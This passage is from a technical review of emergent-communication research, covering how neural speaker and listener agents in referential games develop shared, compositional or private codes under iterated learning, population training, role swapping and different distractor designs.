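| Both | 84.7 | 75.5 | 55.8 |

Replacing only the listener didn't help here, although Rita and colleagues later got large gains that way. The two results are probably compatible because the experiments differed. Ren and colleagues let each listener play thousands of rounds with the speaker before replacing it, which may have given the listener time to memorise, and they tested the language with that same listener. Rita and colleagues replaced the listener after every update and tested the language with a fresh one.

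### Changing the players' design

How easy a language is to learn depends on the learner, so Dagan, Hupkes and Bruni (2020) let the networks' design change along with the language in *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games*. They trained 16 speakers and 16 listeners, picking one of each at random for every round. Training in such groups is now a common way to prevent what Vanderplaetse and colleagues call "extreme co-adaptation" of a single pair. However, *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* found that a listener in a group can also learn each speaker's private code.

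The players described small pictures of a coloured shape, with 162 possible combinations of shape, colour, size and position. Messages had up to five symbols from a vocabulary of four. Over 500,000 updates, Dagan and colleagues replaced four speakers and four listeners every 5,000 updates. In three versions, the newcomers were ordinary untrained networks, which replaced random players in one version, the oldest in another and the worst in the third. In a fourth version, the newcomers also replaced the worst players, but their design was a slightly altered copy of the best player's. Dagan and colleagues ranked players by how well each had done by the age of the youngest, so a fast learner ranked above a slower one that had practised longer.

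All four versions came close to solving the game. The version with changing designs produced the most consistent language across speakers and the highest topographic similarity, and its number of distinct messages was closest to 162. The listeners' networks became much more complex, while the best speaker kept its original design.

Dagan and colleagues then froze one speaker from a finished population and trained new listeners with it. These listeners learned faster than those paired with a speaker from an ordinary two-player game, but only when the population had replaced its worst players, rather than players chosen at random or by age. This fits with what Li and Bowling saw when they replaced listeners gradually. New listeners did best when both they and the speaker came from the version with changing designs. The evidence is limited because each population experiment had four runs, and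 the ten repetitions of each test with new listeners all used the same frozen speaker, so the repetitions don't show how much the languages differed from run to run.

### Does an easy language have to be compositional?

These methods favour languages that networks learn quickly, so they produce compositional languages only if networks learn those fastest. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) provides evidence that they do. New learners picked up the more compositional emergent languages more easily, even when the learners' networks had a different design from the original players'. However, compositionality didn't predict how well a language handled new objects.

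In *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, Kharitonov and Baroni (2020) showed in two experiments that listeners can learn a non-compositional language as fast as a compositional one, or faster, depending on the task. Suppose a message describes a point on a grid and the listener has to report the sum and the difference of its coordinates. A language whose two symbols name the sum and the difference may be easier to learn than one whose symbols name the coordinates, even though the second looks more compositional if one describes points by their coordinates. Ease of learning would then favour a language that suits the listener's task.

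The format of the network's input also affects whether compositional languages become dominant. In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019), each meaning was a pair of numbers giving the counts of two kinds of object. Compositional languages became dominant during iterated learning when the input listed the two numbers side by side or showed a picture, but not when it presented the objects as an unsorted "bag".

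*Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (2023) proves that, in a simple supervised problem, training a series of new learners, each on its predecessor's output, favours mappings with shorter descriptions. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains why gradient descent learns such mappings faster, by analysing how training on one example changes the network's output for others. In a regular language, learning the message for a red circle also moves the message for a red square in the right direction, whereas in an irregular language the examples interfere with each other.

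Iterated learning can amplify biases unrelated to compositionality. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik with words for quantities, such as "at least three". Networks learn such a word more easily if it is monotone. "At least three" is monotone because adding more objects of the right kind never makes it false. Over 300 generations of ten networks each, the words drifted towards monotonicity from random starting points.

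Newer experiments suggest that the copying step needs careful design. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (Elberg, del Rio and colleagues, 2025) used a reconstruction game with computer-generated pictures of shapes in a room. Topographic similarity was 0.244 without iterated learning and rose only to 0.257 when each new speaker imitated its predecessor's messages, the standard method. It reached 0.283 when the new speaker could send any message from which the old listener reconstructed the same picture. On pictures of a robot arm, the three scores were 0.133, 0.135 and 0.156. The looser requirement lets each new speaker find a different code, but even these gains are far smaller than those Ren and colleagues found with 64 simple objects.

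The distribution of meanings can also make iterated learning fail. In *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026) removed the game and trained each network to both produce and interpret messages using its teacher's examples. Meanings and messages were 16-bit strings, so there were 65,536 possible meanings, and each pupil saw the teacher's messages for 320 of them. When all meanings were equally common, the language became fully compositional and stable within about 20 generations.

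De Ponte and colleagues made some meanings much more common than others, as in human languages. The language still became compositional, but the most common meanings kept irregular messages for longer, because a learner that meets a message often can memorise it without a rule. Similarly, the common English verb "to be" has irregular forms such as "am" and "were", while the rarer "to research" is regular. When the researchers instead made some individual bits of the meanings more common than others, pupils failed to reproduce their teachers' language at all, and compositionality stayed around 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

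Researchers have begun to look for the same effects in language models. In a 2025 experiment cited in *From Signals to Structure*, language models passed an invented language down through generations of a referential game, and codes that began with an unrelated message for each object became compositional. Denamganaï tested for private codes between a model that writes descriptions of another model's internal numbers and the partner that reads them. For one of the two models described, a reader that had never trained with the writer did as well on the descriptions as the writer's own partner. For the other, the partner did better when the test used the original wording, which suggests that the pair had developed some private conventions.

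## What changes when agents take both roles or have many partners?

In most of the experiments so far, one network only speaks and the other only listens, whereas people do both. In 1960 the linguist Charles Hockett listed the ability to reproduce any message one can understand among the basic features of human language. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2022) tabulates 15 experiments with neural networks, and the agents swapped roles in only one of them.

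They suspect this helps explain why simulations and people behave differently. In laboratory games where people invent a language while taking turns as speaker and listener, larger groups produce more systematic languages. Galke and colleagues think this is because a person with many partners can't remember each one's peculiar expressions, so the group needs a more transparent language. Neural networks usually have enough weights to memorise every partner's peculiarities, and an agent that only listens never has to speak the language it has learned to understand.

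Giving agents both roles does not guarantee a shared language. The one exception in the table is Graesser, Cho and Kiela's *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (2019), in which two agents saw different parts of a picture, exchanged messages, and then each chose which of ten captions described the whole picture. They did well together, but when an agent played with a copy of itself, success fell to 10 per cent, which is chance. Each agent had its own code and had learned to understand the other's. In communities of three to ten agents, agents did as well with copies of themselves as with others, probably because an agent with several partners has several codes to learn, which is easier if they are the same.

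### One agent, two encoders

*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, by Maxime Toquebiau and colleagues, builds both roles out of the same parts. Each agent has two small networks, called encoders. One turns a candidate's features into an embedding of 64 numbers, and the other turns a symbol into an embedding of the same length. The similarity of a candidate e and a symbol w is the dot product of their embeddings, f(e) and g(w), divided by √64:

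sim(e, w) = f(e) · g(w) / 8

The listener works in the usual way, with these similarities as the candidates' scores. The speaker, which sees the candidates and knows the target t, computes a discrimination score for each of the 100 symbols in the vocabulary:

δ(w) = sim(t, w) − log Σ exp(sim(e, w)), where the sum runs over the distractors e

The second term is a smooth version of the highest similarity between the symbol and any distractor. A symbol therefore scores well if it fits the target much better than it fits the other candidates. Suppose an agent has these similarities for two symbols:

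| Symbol | Target | Distractor 1 | Distractor 2 | Discrimination score | Chance that the agent, as listener, would pick the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 51% |
| B | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.31 | 79% |

Symbol A fits the target better, but it fits the first distractor almost as well, so the speaker prefers B. The last two columns show the same quantity in two forms. If p is the agent's probability of picking the target when it receives the symbol, the discrimination score is log(p/(1 − p)). Each speaker therefore favours symbols that it would itself interpret correctly.

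To test the discrimination score, Toquebiau and colleagues also trained speakers that chose symbols only by their similarity to the target. With ten candidates, populations of these agents reached 38 per cent success on photographs of faces and 10 per cent (chance level) on COCO photographs. Populations trained with the discrimination score and no other help reached 99 and 98 per cent.

### The imitation loss

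Both agents adjust their weights after every round. The speaker uses REINFORCE, and the listener minimises a loss with two terms:

L = −log p(t | w) − 0.2 · log π(w | t)

The first term is the usual listener loss, where p(t | w) is the probability that the listener gave to the target. The second term is the imitation loss. Once the listener knows the target, it computes π(w | t), the probability that it would have sent the same symbol as the speaker, and adjusts its weights to raise that probability.

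The imitation loss also discourages synonyms. Suppose an agent usually sends 12 for a bald man and then receives 40 for one. The first term teaches it that 40 fits this target, but does not directly discourage it from sending 12. The second term raises the score of 40 and lowers the scores of all other symbols for this target, including 12.

Toquebiau and colleagues measured the result by conventionality, the probability that two randomly chosen agents send the same symbol for the same target and candidates. If N agents see the same scene and u(w) of them send symbol w, it is:

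Σ u(w) · (u(w) − 1) / (N(N − 1)), summed over the symbols

If seven of ten agents send one symbol and the other three send another, conventionality for that scene is (7·6 + 3·2)/90, or 53 per cent. The population's conventionality is the average over many scenes.

### Fixed roles against both roles

The main comparison used CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, with ten candidates per round. In the fixed-role version, five agents always spoke and five always listened. In the other versions, all ten agents did both jobs. Each agent took part in the same number of rounds on average, and each population trained for 2 million rounds.

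| Population of ten agents | Success (%) | Conventionality (%) | Symbols that made up 95% of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both roles, with imitation | 97.4 | 82.7 | 36 |
| Both roles, without imitation | 98.6 | 68.4 | 77 |
| Fixed roles, without imitation | 88.5 | 13.8 | 62 |
| Fixed roles, with imitation | 86.1 | 18.9 | not given |

Taking both roles affected conventionality far more than imitation did. Imitation added 14 points when agents had both roles and 5 when they had fixed ones, and it slightly lowered success in both cases. When Toquebiau and colleagues gave the imitation loss five times as much weight, agents with both roles reached 87 per cent conventionality, but their success fell to 89 per cent.

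The fixed-role population had not finished learning after 2 million rounds, so its low conventionality might have been due to slow training. To check this, the researchers trained both kinds of population until they reached 95 per cent success. Agents with both roles (and imitation) needed about 500,000 rounds and ended with 74 per cent conventionality. Agents with fixed roles needed about 20 million rounds and ended with 16 per cent, so the extra training had hardly brought the speakers' codes together.

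The difference in speed probably has a separate cause. A fixed speaker learns only through REINFORCE, and in this setup only after a success. An agent with both roles also learns from the right answer each time it listens, and this updates the same weights it uses to speak. Imitation doesn't explain the speed of these agents, since they reached 95 per cent after about 400,000 rounds without it.

### Why private codes survive

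The fixed speakers used different subsets of the vocabulary, and the listeners learned them all. This took little capacity. In a similar game, each agent had only about 52,000 weights. A listener's reward doesn't depend on whether two speakers agree. If one speaker sends symbol 12 for bald men and another sends 40, a listener can treat them as synonyms. It has difficulty only if two speakers use the same symbol to mean different things, because it doesn't know who is speaking.

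Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023) had already worked out the mathematics in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*. Suppose N speakers all play with all the listeners, and speaker i sends message m for object x with probability πᵢ(m|x). Each listener then receives messages from the average speaker, π̄(m|x) = (1/N) Σ πᵢ(m|x). Listeners that learn perfectly all become the ideal listener of the previous section for this average speaker, so they interpret messages in the same way, and the speakers' average reward is what a single speaker using π̄ would receive. With perfect learning, fifty speakers and fifty listeners therefore solve the same problem as one pair, and have no more reason to develop a common or regular language. Real networks learn imperfectly, so population size could still matter during training.

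An experiment by Toquebiau and colleagues with different vocabulary sizes supports this account. If speakers keep private codes by using different symbols, a small vocabulary should force them to overlap. Conventionality among fixed speakers was 81 per cent with 10 symbols and 6 per cent with 500. But 10 symbols were too few to play the game well, so a designer would have to find a vocabulary just large enough for the task. Agents with both roles didn't need this tuning. Their conventionality stayed above 81 per cent with any vocabulary from 35 to 500 symbols, and 31 to 35 symbols made up nearly all their messages.

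An agent that will later speak has a reason to use the symbols it has heard, because its partners have heard them too. If it uses the same weights for listening and speaking, this happens partly by default, since learning what a symbol means changes the agent's score for sending it.

### Newcomers, batches and a thousand agents

Toquebiau and colleagues next tested whether conventional languages are easier for a newcomer to learn. They trained populations of 100 agents in a game about colours, varied the weight of the imitation loss from 0 to 1, and stopped training each population when it reached 95 per cent success. They then added one untrained agent, which only listened. It needed about 10,000 rounds on average to reach 95 per cent success in populations trained without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 in those with the strongest imitation. The conventional languages also used fewer symbols,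 so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of agreement from the benefit of a smaller vocabulary.

In most earlier experiments, two agents played a batch of perhaps 32 to 1,024 rounds together before each update. To test the effect of batch size, the researchers trained 100 agents on CelebA for 10 million rounds with batches of 1, 10, 100 and 500, tuning the learning rate for each size. Both success and conventionality fell as the batches grew.

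Larger batches mean fewer updates and longer stretches with one partner, during which two agents can adapt only to each other. A further set of runs kept partners together for the same number of rounds but updated them after each round. Success still fell as the stretches grew longer, but at 10 and 100 rounds these agents did better than the batched ones, so both the number of updates and the time with one partner seem to matter. Batching is standard in the field, so it may partly explain some of the failures to find shared languages in earlier populations.

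The researchers also increased the population to 1,000 agents in a game with two candidates taken from everyday photographs. Each agent played 100,000 rounds on average.

| Agents | Total rounds | Success (%) | Conventionality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500,000 | 99.0 | 91.2 |
| 100 | 5 million | 97.4 | 91.6 |
| 1,000 | 50 million | 95.9 | 92.0 |

Agreement among 1,000 agents with no central control is a strong result, but the game made agreement easy. In the main runs with ten agents, about four symbols made up 95 per cent of the messages, and guessing would have succeeded half the time.

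The meaning of the symbols is less clear. The researchers compared the faces with human labels that the agents never saw. Symbol 71 was associated with smiling, young and blond people, and symbol 93 with men, grey hair and not being young. Because the speaker sees the distractors, 93 could mean "the older man" or "older than the others". The comparison can't distinguish these meanings because it measures how much more often the target had a feature than the distractors did.

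### Do larger populations make more regular languages?

Toquebiau's agents send one symbol at a time, so their messages have no parts and cannot be compositional. The experiment shows that large populations can agree on a language, but not whether population size makes a language more regular, as it seems to for people. Results from earlier studies with longer messages and mostly fixed roles differ depending on how the agents learn.

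Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, trained 1, 10 and 50 pairs of speakers and listeners on photographs, with 1,024 candidates, messages of ten symbols and partners that changed at random. On new pictures of faces, average success was 89.0 per cent for one pair, 91.1 for 10 and 90.7 for 50. On ImageNet it fell slightly, from 96.1 for one pair to 95.8 for 10 and 95.3 for 50. Training ten pairs together takes about as much computation as training ten pairs separately, so the researchers also compared the populations with the best of ten separate pairs, which scored 90.7 per cent on faces and 97.6 on ImageNet. By that comparison, the populations had almost no benefit.

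Chaabouni and colleagues improved the populations' success by adding a form of imitation. From time to time, they picked a group of speakers and trained the others in the group to send the same messages as the one with the best recent results. With 50 pairs, this raised success on new pictures to 92.8 per cent for faces and 96.7 per cent for ImageNet. Letting the listeners vote on the target added another 0.2 to 0.3 points. They did not use topographic similarity to judge the populations, because in their tests with single pairs it had almost no correlation with success on new photographs.

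Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication*, measured regularity directly in a reconstruction game with 256 objects. When all agents learned at the same speed, larger populations did not develop more regular languages, and they were somewhat less successful on new objects. The researchers then varied learning speed by giving each agent a probability of being updated after a round. In populations with two speakers and two listeners, topographic similarity and success on new objects rose when the speakers learned faster than the listeners. Changing everyone's speed together made little difference.

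The split of the loss in the previous section helps explain this. A listener that learns much faster than its speaker is nearly ideal, so the speaker's only incentive is to be unambiguous. A slow listener is more like a fixed audience. The speaker has to find the few messages that the listener already interprets well, and two speakers with the same listener tend to find the same ones. Rita and colleagues also suggest that slow listeners favour codes that are easy to learn.

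Next, they gave every agent its own speed, drawn at random from a skewed distribution. This time size did help. As populations grew from 2 speakers and 2 listeners to 20 of each, topographic similarity rose by 22 per cent on average, the speakers' messages became nearly identical, and results varied less from run to run. One likely reason is that a larger population is more likely to include a very slow listener. With their distribution, the chance that at least one listener updates in fewer than a tenth of its rounds is about 18 per cent with 2 listeners and 87 per cent with 20. But even the largest mixed populations did worse than the best small population whose speeds the researchers had set by hand. Larger populations may therefore do better mainly because they are more likely to include good learning speeds by chance.

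Michel and colleagues paired each listener with one speaker, as the two halves of a single agent, and changed training so that the listener learned only from that speaker's messages. Speakers still earned rewards from every listener they played with. Because a listener no longer adapts to other speakers, those speakers have to adapt to it, and the easiest way to be understood by everyone is to use the same code.

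To test this, they arranged 20 such agents in a ring, where each played only with itself and its two neighbours. They then paired agents that had never played together.

| Objects | Listener learns from | Success with training partners (%) | Success with new partners (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | all its partners | 97.1 | 5.4 |
| ImageNet photographs | its own speaker only | 99.8 | 96.2 |
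| Lists of four features | all its partners | 99.9 | 7.8 |
| Lists of four features | its own speaker only | 99.8 | 40.4 |

Under the usual training, a listener could interpret its neighbours but almost no other agents. Under the new method, a shared language spread around the ring, though it spread unevenly with lists of features. Graesser and colleagues had seen something similar when they connected two communities of ten agents that already had their own languages. When agents played across communities twice as often as within them, pairs from different communities that had never met succeeded 66 per cent of the time. When one community was larger, its language took over. When the two were the same size, a new and simpler language emerged, which the researchers compared to a creole.

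Michel and colleagues measured how population size affects the regularity of languages when all the agents play with one another. Under the usual training, topographic similarity, their measure of regularity, was about 0.30 with both 3 and 20 pairs. When listeners learned only from their own speaker, it was about 0.10 higher with 20 pairs than with 5. In populations of ten, it dropped if listeners learned from other speakers even a tenth of the time. Larger populations thus developed more regular languages only when listeners could not learn everyone's code.

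In *NeLLCom-X*, Lian, Verhoef and Bisazza (2024) object that people do keep learning from everyone they listen to. In their framework, each agent learns from all its partners, and its speaking and listening networks share the embeddings of words and meanings. The experimenters first teach the agents a small language. Each sentence describes who did what to whom, with the verb last and the other two words in either order. "Fox crow praise" could therefore mean that the fox praises the crow or the reverse, unless the speaker adds an optional marker after the object. An efficient language either fixes the order and drops the marker, or keeps the order free and uses the marker.

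Sharing embeddings was not enough to make the agents consistent. Lian and colleagues paired agents that had learned opposite word orders, and the partners learned to understand each other. But many pairs ended up speaking with opposite orders, so each agent could no longer understand its own sentences, much like Graesser's two agents. Having each agent play a turn with itself after every ten turns with partners prevented this. Toquebiau's agents stayed consistent without self-play, probably because each uses one set of weights for both roles.

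*Emergence of linguistic universals in neural agents via artificial language learning* (Lian, 2025) shows that self-play alone pushes a language towards efficiency. Agents first learned a language with fixed order in which two thirds of the sentences had a marker. After 60 turns of playing with themselves, they used the marker in half of their sentences and still understood about 95 per cent of their own sentences.

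Lian and colleagues then compared groups of 2, 4, 8 and 20 agents, all taught the same language with random word order and a marker in half the sentences. Each agent had about 200 turns with partners, regardless of group size. Across groups, the correlation between how free the word order was and how often agents used the marker rose from 0.32 for pairs to 0.73 for groups of 20. Larger groups also settled on a more consistent order. Pairs that trained for twice as long still reached only 0.33, so too little training does not explain their weaker correlation. However, the figure for groups of 20 comes from ten groups, and the researchers did not run the same groups with fixed roles, so it is unclear whether group size mattered because agents took both roles.

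## How do the objects on show change the messages?

A speaker earns its reward by distinguishing the target from the other candidates, so the number and kind of candidates affect what is useful for it to say. In 2018, Lazaridou and colleagues studied this with objects shown either as lists of attributes or as raw pictures. Their speaker saw only the target, unlike the 2017 speaker. The speaker and listener both learned by REINFORCE.

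### Concepts as lists of attributes

The first experiments used 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, sofa and car. The players received each one as a list of 573 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it has a tail. They trained on 363 of the concepts, with five candidates per round and a vocabulary of 100 symbols. Only the maximum message length varied.

| Maximum length | Different messages | Success (%) | Symbols used | Topographic similarity |
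|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 92.0 | 10 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 293 | 98.2 | 17 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 355 | 98.5 | 40 | 0.26 |

The speaker could have sent more than 10,000 different messages of up to two symbols. It used 31, about one for every 12 concepts, and the listener still found the target 92 per cent of the time.

A simple upper limit on success explains how. Suppose the speaker always sends the same message for the same object and uses each of M messages for an equal share of the objects. The K candidates are independent random draws, and each is equally likely to be the target. If five candidates have the messages a, a, b, c and d, a listener that knows the language perfectly always wins when the target is b, c or d, and wins half the time when it is one of the two a's. On average it wins four rounds in five, which is the number of different messages among the candidates divided by the number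 of candidates. A given message is missing from all K candidates with probability (1 − 1/M)^K, so on average the candidates have M(1 − (1 − 1/M)^K) different messages between them. This gives:

success ≤ (M/K) · (1 − (1 − 1/M)^K)

With two candidates, the limit on accuracy is 1 − 1/(2M) for a speaker with M symbols, or 75 per cent with two symbols. With 31 messages and five candidates the limit is 93.8 per cent, and the players came within two points of it. A separate message for every concept could have raised that limit by only about six points.

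The limit is lower if the speaker uses some messages more than others, and slightly higher if no object can appear twice in a round, as in this game. It doesn't apply when the distractors tend to resemble the target, or when the speaker can see the distractors, which is how the 2017 agents won 99 per cent of rounds with two symbols.

Lazaridou and colleagues think the speaker got stuck with 31 messages because ambiguous languages are easy to find and nearly as good as precise ones. To improve on such a language, the speaker has to try messages that the listener doesn't yet understand. This fits Kharitonov and colleagues' finding that emergent languages are almost as simple as the task allows. Lazaridou and colleagues allowed longer messages because Skyrms had suggested that players can escape partial pooling if they are free to invent new signals. With up to ten symbols, the speaker had almost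 one message per concept.

### New objects and realistic distractors

The researchers then tested the players on the 100 real concepts left out of training and on two sets of "chimeras", objects with attributes drawn at random. In one set, common attributes were more likely, which might give a mouse-like animal with wheels. In the other, all attributes were equally likely, which might give a square, red, furry, metallic object. The table shows communicative success and, in brackets, the share of messages that the speaker had never used in training.

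| Objects | Up to 2 symbols | Up to 5 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New real concepts | 74.2% (1%) | 76.8% (70%) | 81.6% (98%) |
| Chimeras, common attributes more likely | 39.3% (5%) | 40.5% (88%) | 47.0% (99%) |
| Chimeras, all attributes equally likely | 31.2% (3%) | 32.2% (87%) | 42.6% (100%) |

With short messages, the speaker reused old messages for new concepts. With long messages, it produced new ones, and the listener usually interpreted them correctly for real concepts. This suggests that the messages had some structure, but doesn't show that their parts had separate meanings. Even untrained networks sent somewhat similar messages for similar objects, so the listener may have succeeded because a new message resembled a familiar one. Scores for chimeras were all above the 20 per cent expected from guessing. But they were far below those for real concepts, so the players relied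 heavily on attributes occurring in familiar combinations.

The distractors in these games were random, but in real life a goat is more likely to be near sheep than near an aubergine. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore ran a version in which distractors appeared with the target about as often as the two appear together in COCO photo captions. The players quickly reached up to 40 per cent success by guessing among the candidates that fitted the topic, but then learned more slowly than with random distractors.

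The choice of distractors also changed which concepts shared a message. With random distractors, concepts with the same message had a median similarity of 0.26 when messages had up to two symbols and 0.43 when they had up to five. With realistic distractors, these figures fell to 0.15 and 0.17. A speaker that uses one message for sheep and goats will often confuse its listener if the two appear together, but using one message for two things that rarely appear together causes little confusion. Realistic distractors can therefore make an ambiguous language look less sensible to a person, even though the ambiguity suits the situations the players face.

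### Raw pictures

In the second set of experiments, the players saw computer-generated pictures of a single object on a floor. The objects came in eight colours and five shapes, and the 100 pictures of each combination varied in the floor's colour and the object's position. The players had no pretrained vision network, so they had to use the game's reward to learn how to process the pictures.

Lazaridou and colleagues compared four games. Game A had 20 candidates, and games B and C had two. In game C, the target was in a different place in the listener's picture than in the speaker's, much as the 2017 players sometimes saw different photographs. Game D was like game C but had only five colours, so that there were as many colours as shapes. The table includes the upper limit from the formula and the success of simulated players that always match the colour and otherwise guess.

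| Game | Candidates | Different messages | Success (%) | Limit for that many messages (%) | Success from colour alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1,068 | 93.7 | 99.1 | 37.2 |
| B | 2 | 13 | 93.2 | 96.2 | 93.2 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| D | 2 | 5 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 89.6 |

Success on new pictures was within half a point of these figures in every game. In game D the players slightly exceeded the limit, which could be due to chance in the test rounds.

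Games A and B differed only in the number of candidates, yet the speaker used 1,068 messages in game A and 13 in game B. With 13 messages, the agents could have won at most 52 per cent of rounds in game A. But the formula gives only a minimum, and about 145 equally common messages would have been enough to win 93.7 per cent, so the speaker in game A used far more than necessary.

The rewards also explain why the speakers in the smaller games said so little. In games B and C, players that match both colour and shape win 98.8 per cent of rounds, less than six points more than players that match colour alone. In game D they win 98.5 per cent, about nine points more. With 20 candidates, matching shape as well as colour raises success from 37.2 to 80.4 per cent.

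The content of the messages changed too. In game A, the start of a message gave the object's horizontal position and the end gave its vertical position, a strategy that people often use in such games. In game B the messages had no clear relation to the objects' properties, and topographic similarity was 0.006. In game C, where absolute position was no longer useful, the messages mainly described colour. In game D the five messages corresponded exactly to the five colours.

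Naming only the shape would have earned the same reward in game D, so the preference for colour must come from the pictures or the networks. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify properties from the speaker's visual features. In game D, the classifiers identified the colour 82 per cent of the time and the shape 47 per cent. In game A, they identified the shape 90 per cent of the time and the colour 25 per cent. The speakers' visual features therefore captured different properties depending on the game, although games A and B used the same pictures.

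Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that these languages overfit to the game. They compared them to the private names that people invent when they repeatedly describe the same abstract figures to each other. Some of their training runs failed to converge. They recommended more complex games and tests in which players have to transfer their language to other games.

Rodríguez Luna, Ponti and colleagues (2020) used the idea behind game C in *Internal and external pressures on language emergence*. They varied the position and brightness of objects, because people recognise an object as the same under changing conditions. They also varied how often objects appeared and added a penalty on messages. Together, these changes made the languages less redundant and more focused on high-level concepts, and the players generalised better.

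### How many distractors, and which ones?

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Expressivity of Emergent Languages is a Trade-off between Contextual Complexity and Unpredictability*, tested how the number of candidates in a game affects how useful the resulting language is in other games. Their 10,000 objects had four attributes with ten values each. The speaker saw only the target and sent six symbols from a vocabulary of ten. They varied the number of candidates from 2 to all 10,000.

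They expected two effects. One is complexity, the chance that some distractor closely resembles the target. For each object, 36 others differ from it in a single attribute. One random distractor has a 0.4 per cent chance of being among these 36, while a set of 999 has about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The other is unpredictability, the share of an object's distractors that change from one pass through the data to the next. This share is almost 1 with two candidates and zero with 10,000, because every object is then always a candidate.

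To compare the languages, they recorded the speaker's message for every object, trained a new listener on 90 per cent of these messages in a game of a different size, and tested it on the remaining 10 per cent. They also trained players in games where each object always appeared with the same distractors, which removes the unpredictability.

| Candidates when the language emerged | Different messages | New listener, 100 candidates (%) | New listener, 10,000 candidates (%) | Same, if the original distractors never changed (%) |
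|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,872 | 60.4 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 8,566 | 90.8 | 31.9 | 18.8 |
| 100 | 9,548 | 98.1 | 70.0 | 58.7 |
| 1,000 | 9,802 | 98.8 | 80.3 | 76.9 |
| 2,500 | 9,839 | 98.9 | 80.6 | 78.8 |
| 10,000 | 9,857 | 98.9 | 78.3 | – |

Languages that emerged in games with few candidates were much less useful in other settings, only partly because some objects shared a message. When every object is a candidate, the highest possible success rate is the number of distinct messages divided by the number of objects. This limit was 86 per cent for the language that emerged with ten candidates, but the new listener reached only 32 per cent, evidently because it couldn't interpret the messages for unfamiliar objects.

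Changing distractors also helped, especially in small games. The evidence that very large games are worse than medium-sized ones is weaker, since success fell by only about two points between 2,500 and 10,000 candidates. Guo and colleagues found that medium-sized games still did better when they used larger networks or allowed more messages. However, their training method used the candidates as the batch, so larger games meant fewer updates per pass through the objects. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of fewer updates from that of predictable distractors.

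They were surprised that players with two candidates used almost 3,000 messages, because they thought 40 would be enough, one for each value of each attribute. Forty messages are enough only if the speaker can see the distractor and choose an attribute that differs. A speaker that sees only the target and uses 40 messages equally often will lose one round in 80.

The training loss also affected the number of messages. With the loss that most earlier work used, the speaker used fewer than 500 messages for the 10,000 objects. With a contrastive loss, which treats the other targets in a batch as each target's distractors, it used thousands. Guo and colleagues advised using more than 1,000 candidates, or a tenth of the objects when there are few. Many earlier games had used between 2 and 20 candidates.

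Success rates from games with different distractors are hard to compare. Omoto and Taniguchi kept the same messages and listener and found that success dropped substantially when they replaced random distractors with hard ones.

Harder distractors can also make a speaker more precise. The speakers in *Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind* (2023) learned to describe pictures in English. Those trained with difficult distractors produced more fluent descriptions that were at least one word longer on average. One of them correctly mentioned a baseball bat where a speaker with ordinary training mentioned an umbrella. But training with difficult distractors didn't consistently improve success when the distractors were easy.

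### When a scene is too hard

Difficult distractors encourage players to be precise only if the players start communicating at all. Künkele and Dobnik (2025) tested this in *Learning to Refer*, using computer-generated scenes of objects that varied in shape, size and colour. The speaker received each object's image, with the target first. The listener saw the whole scene and had to mark the area around the target. The score was the share of the listener's probability that fell in that area.

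The researchers made three sets of 10,000 scenes. "Dale-2" scenes had one distractor and "Dale-5" scenes had four, with attributes assigned at random. "CLEVR color" scenes had six to nine distractors, all with the target's shape and size, so only colour could identify the target. Each pair of players had a different combination of vocabulary size and maximum message length. The table compares 20 of these pairs with a listener that received random messages.

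| Scenes | Random messages (%) | Best pair (%) | Pairs clearly better than random messages | Listener given English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dale-2 | 62.2 | 96.2 | 17 of 20 | 95.2 |
| Dale-5 | 49.6 | 84.0 | 5 of 20 | 92.2 |
| CLEVR color | 41.7 | 67.9 | 2 of 20 | 95.3 |

The colour scenes need the simplest language, since naming eight colours would be enough, but almost no pair developed one. The listener could distinguish the colours, as it scored 95 per cent on these scenes when it learned from English descriptions. A speaker trained to produce those descriptions got them exactly right in 93 per cent of the colour scenes. Each network could therefore learn its half of the task when the language already existed, but inventing one together was difficult.

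In the early rounds, a speaker that starts to distinguish colours gets little useful feedback if its listener has to search among up to ten similar objects. Hard distractors may therefore keep a language from starting, while easy ones let it start but put little pressure on it to become precise. Vocabulary size also mattered. Both successful pairs on the colour scenes had 10 or 16 symbols and messages of up to three or four symbols.

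### Sets instead of single objects

All these games ask the speaker to identify one object, whereas people also talk about kinds of things. Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, asked speakers to communicate what a group of objects has in common. They compared three games with ten targets and ten distractors:

- In the reference game, the targets were ten copies of one picture, such as a particular red triangle.
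- In the set reference game, the targets were ten different pictures that fit one concept, such as "red triangle", and both players saw the same pictures.
- In the concept game, the targets also fit one concept, but the speaker and listener saw different pictures.

The speaker saw which pictures were targets, and the listener had to decide whether each picture was a target, so guessing would be right half the time. The two set-based games included 312 concepts, among them "blue", "blue or rectangle" and "not red". Such concepts are impossible to test with a single object, because a blue circle is always both blue and a circle. Mu and Goodman also ran the games with photographs of birds, where each species was a concept and each game had five targets and five distractors.

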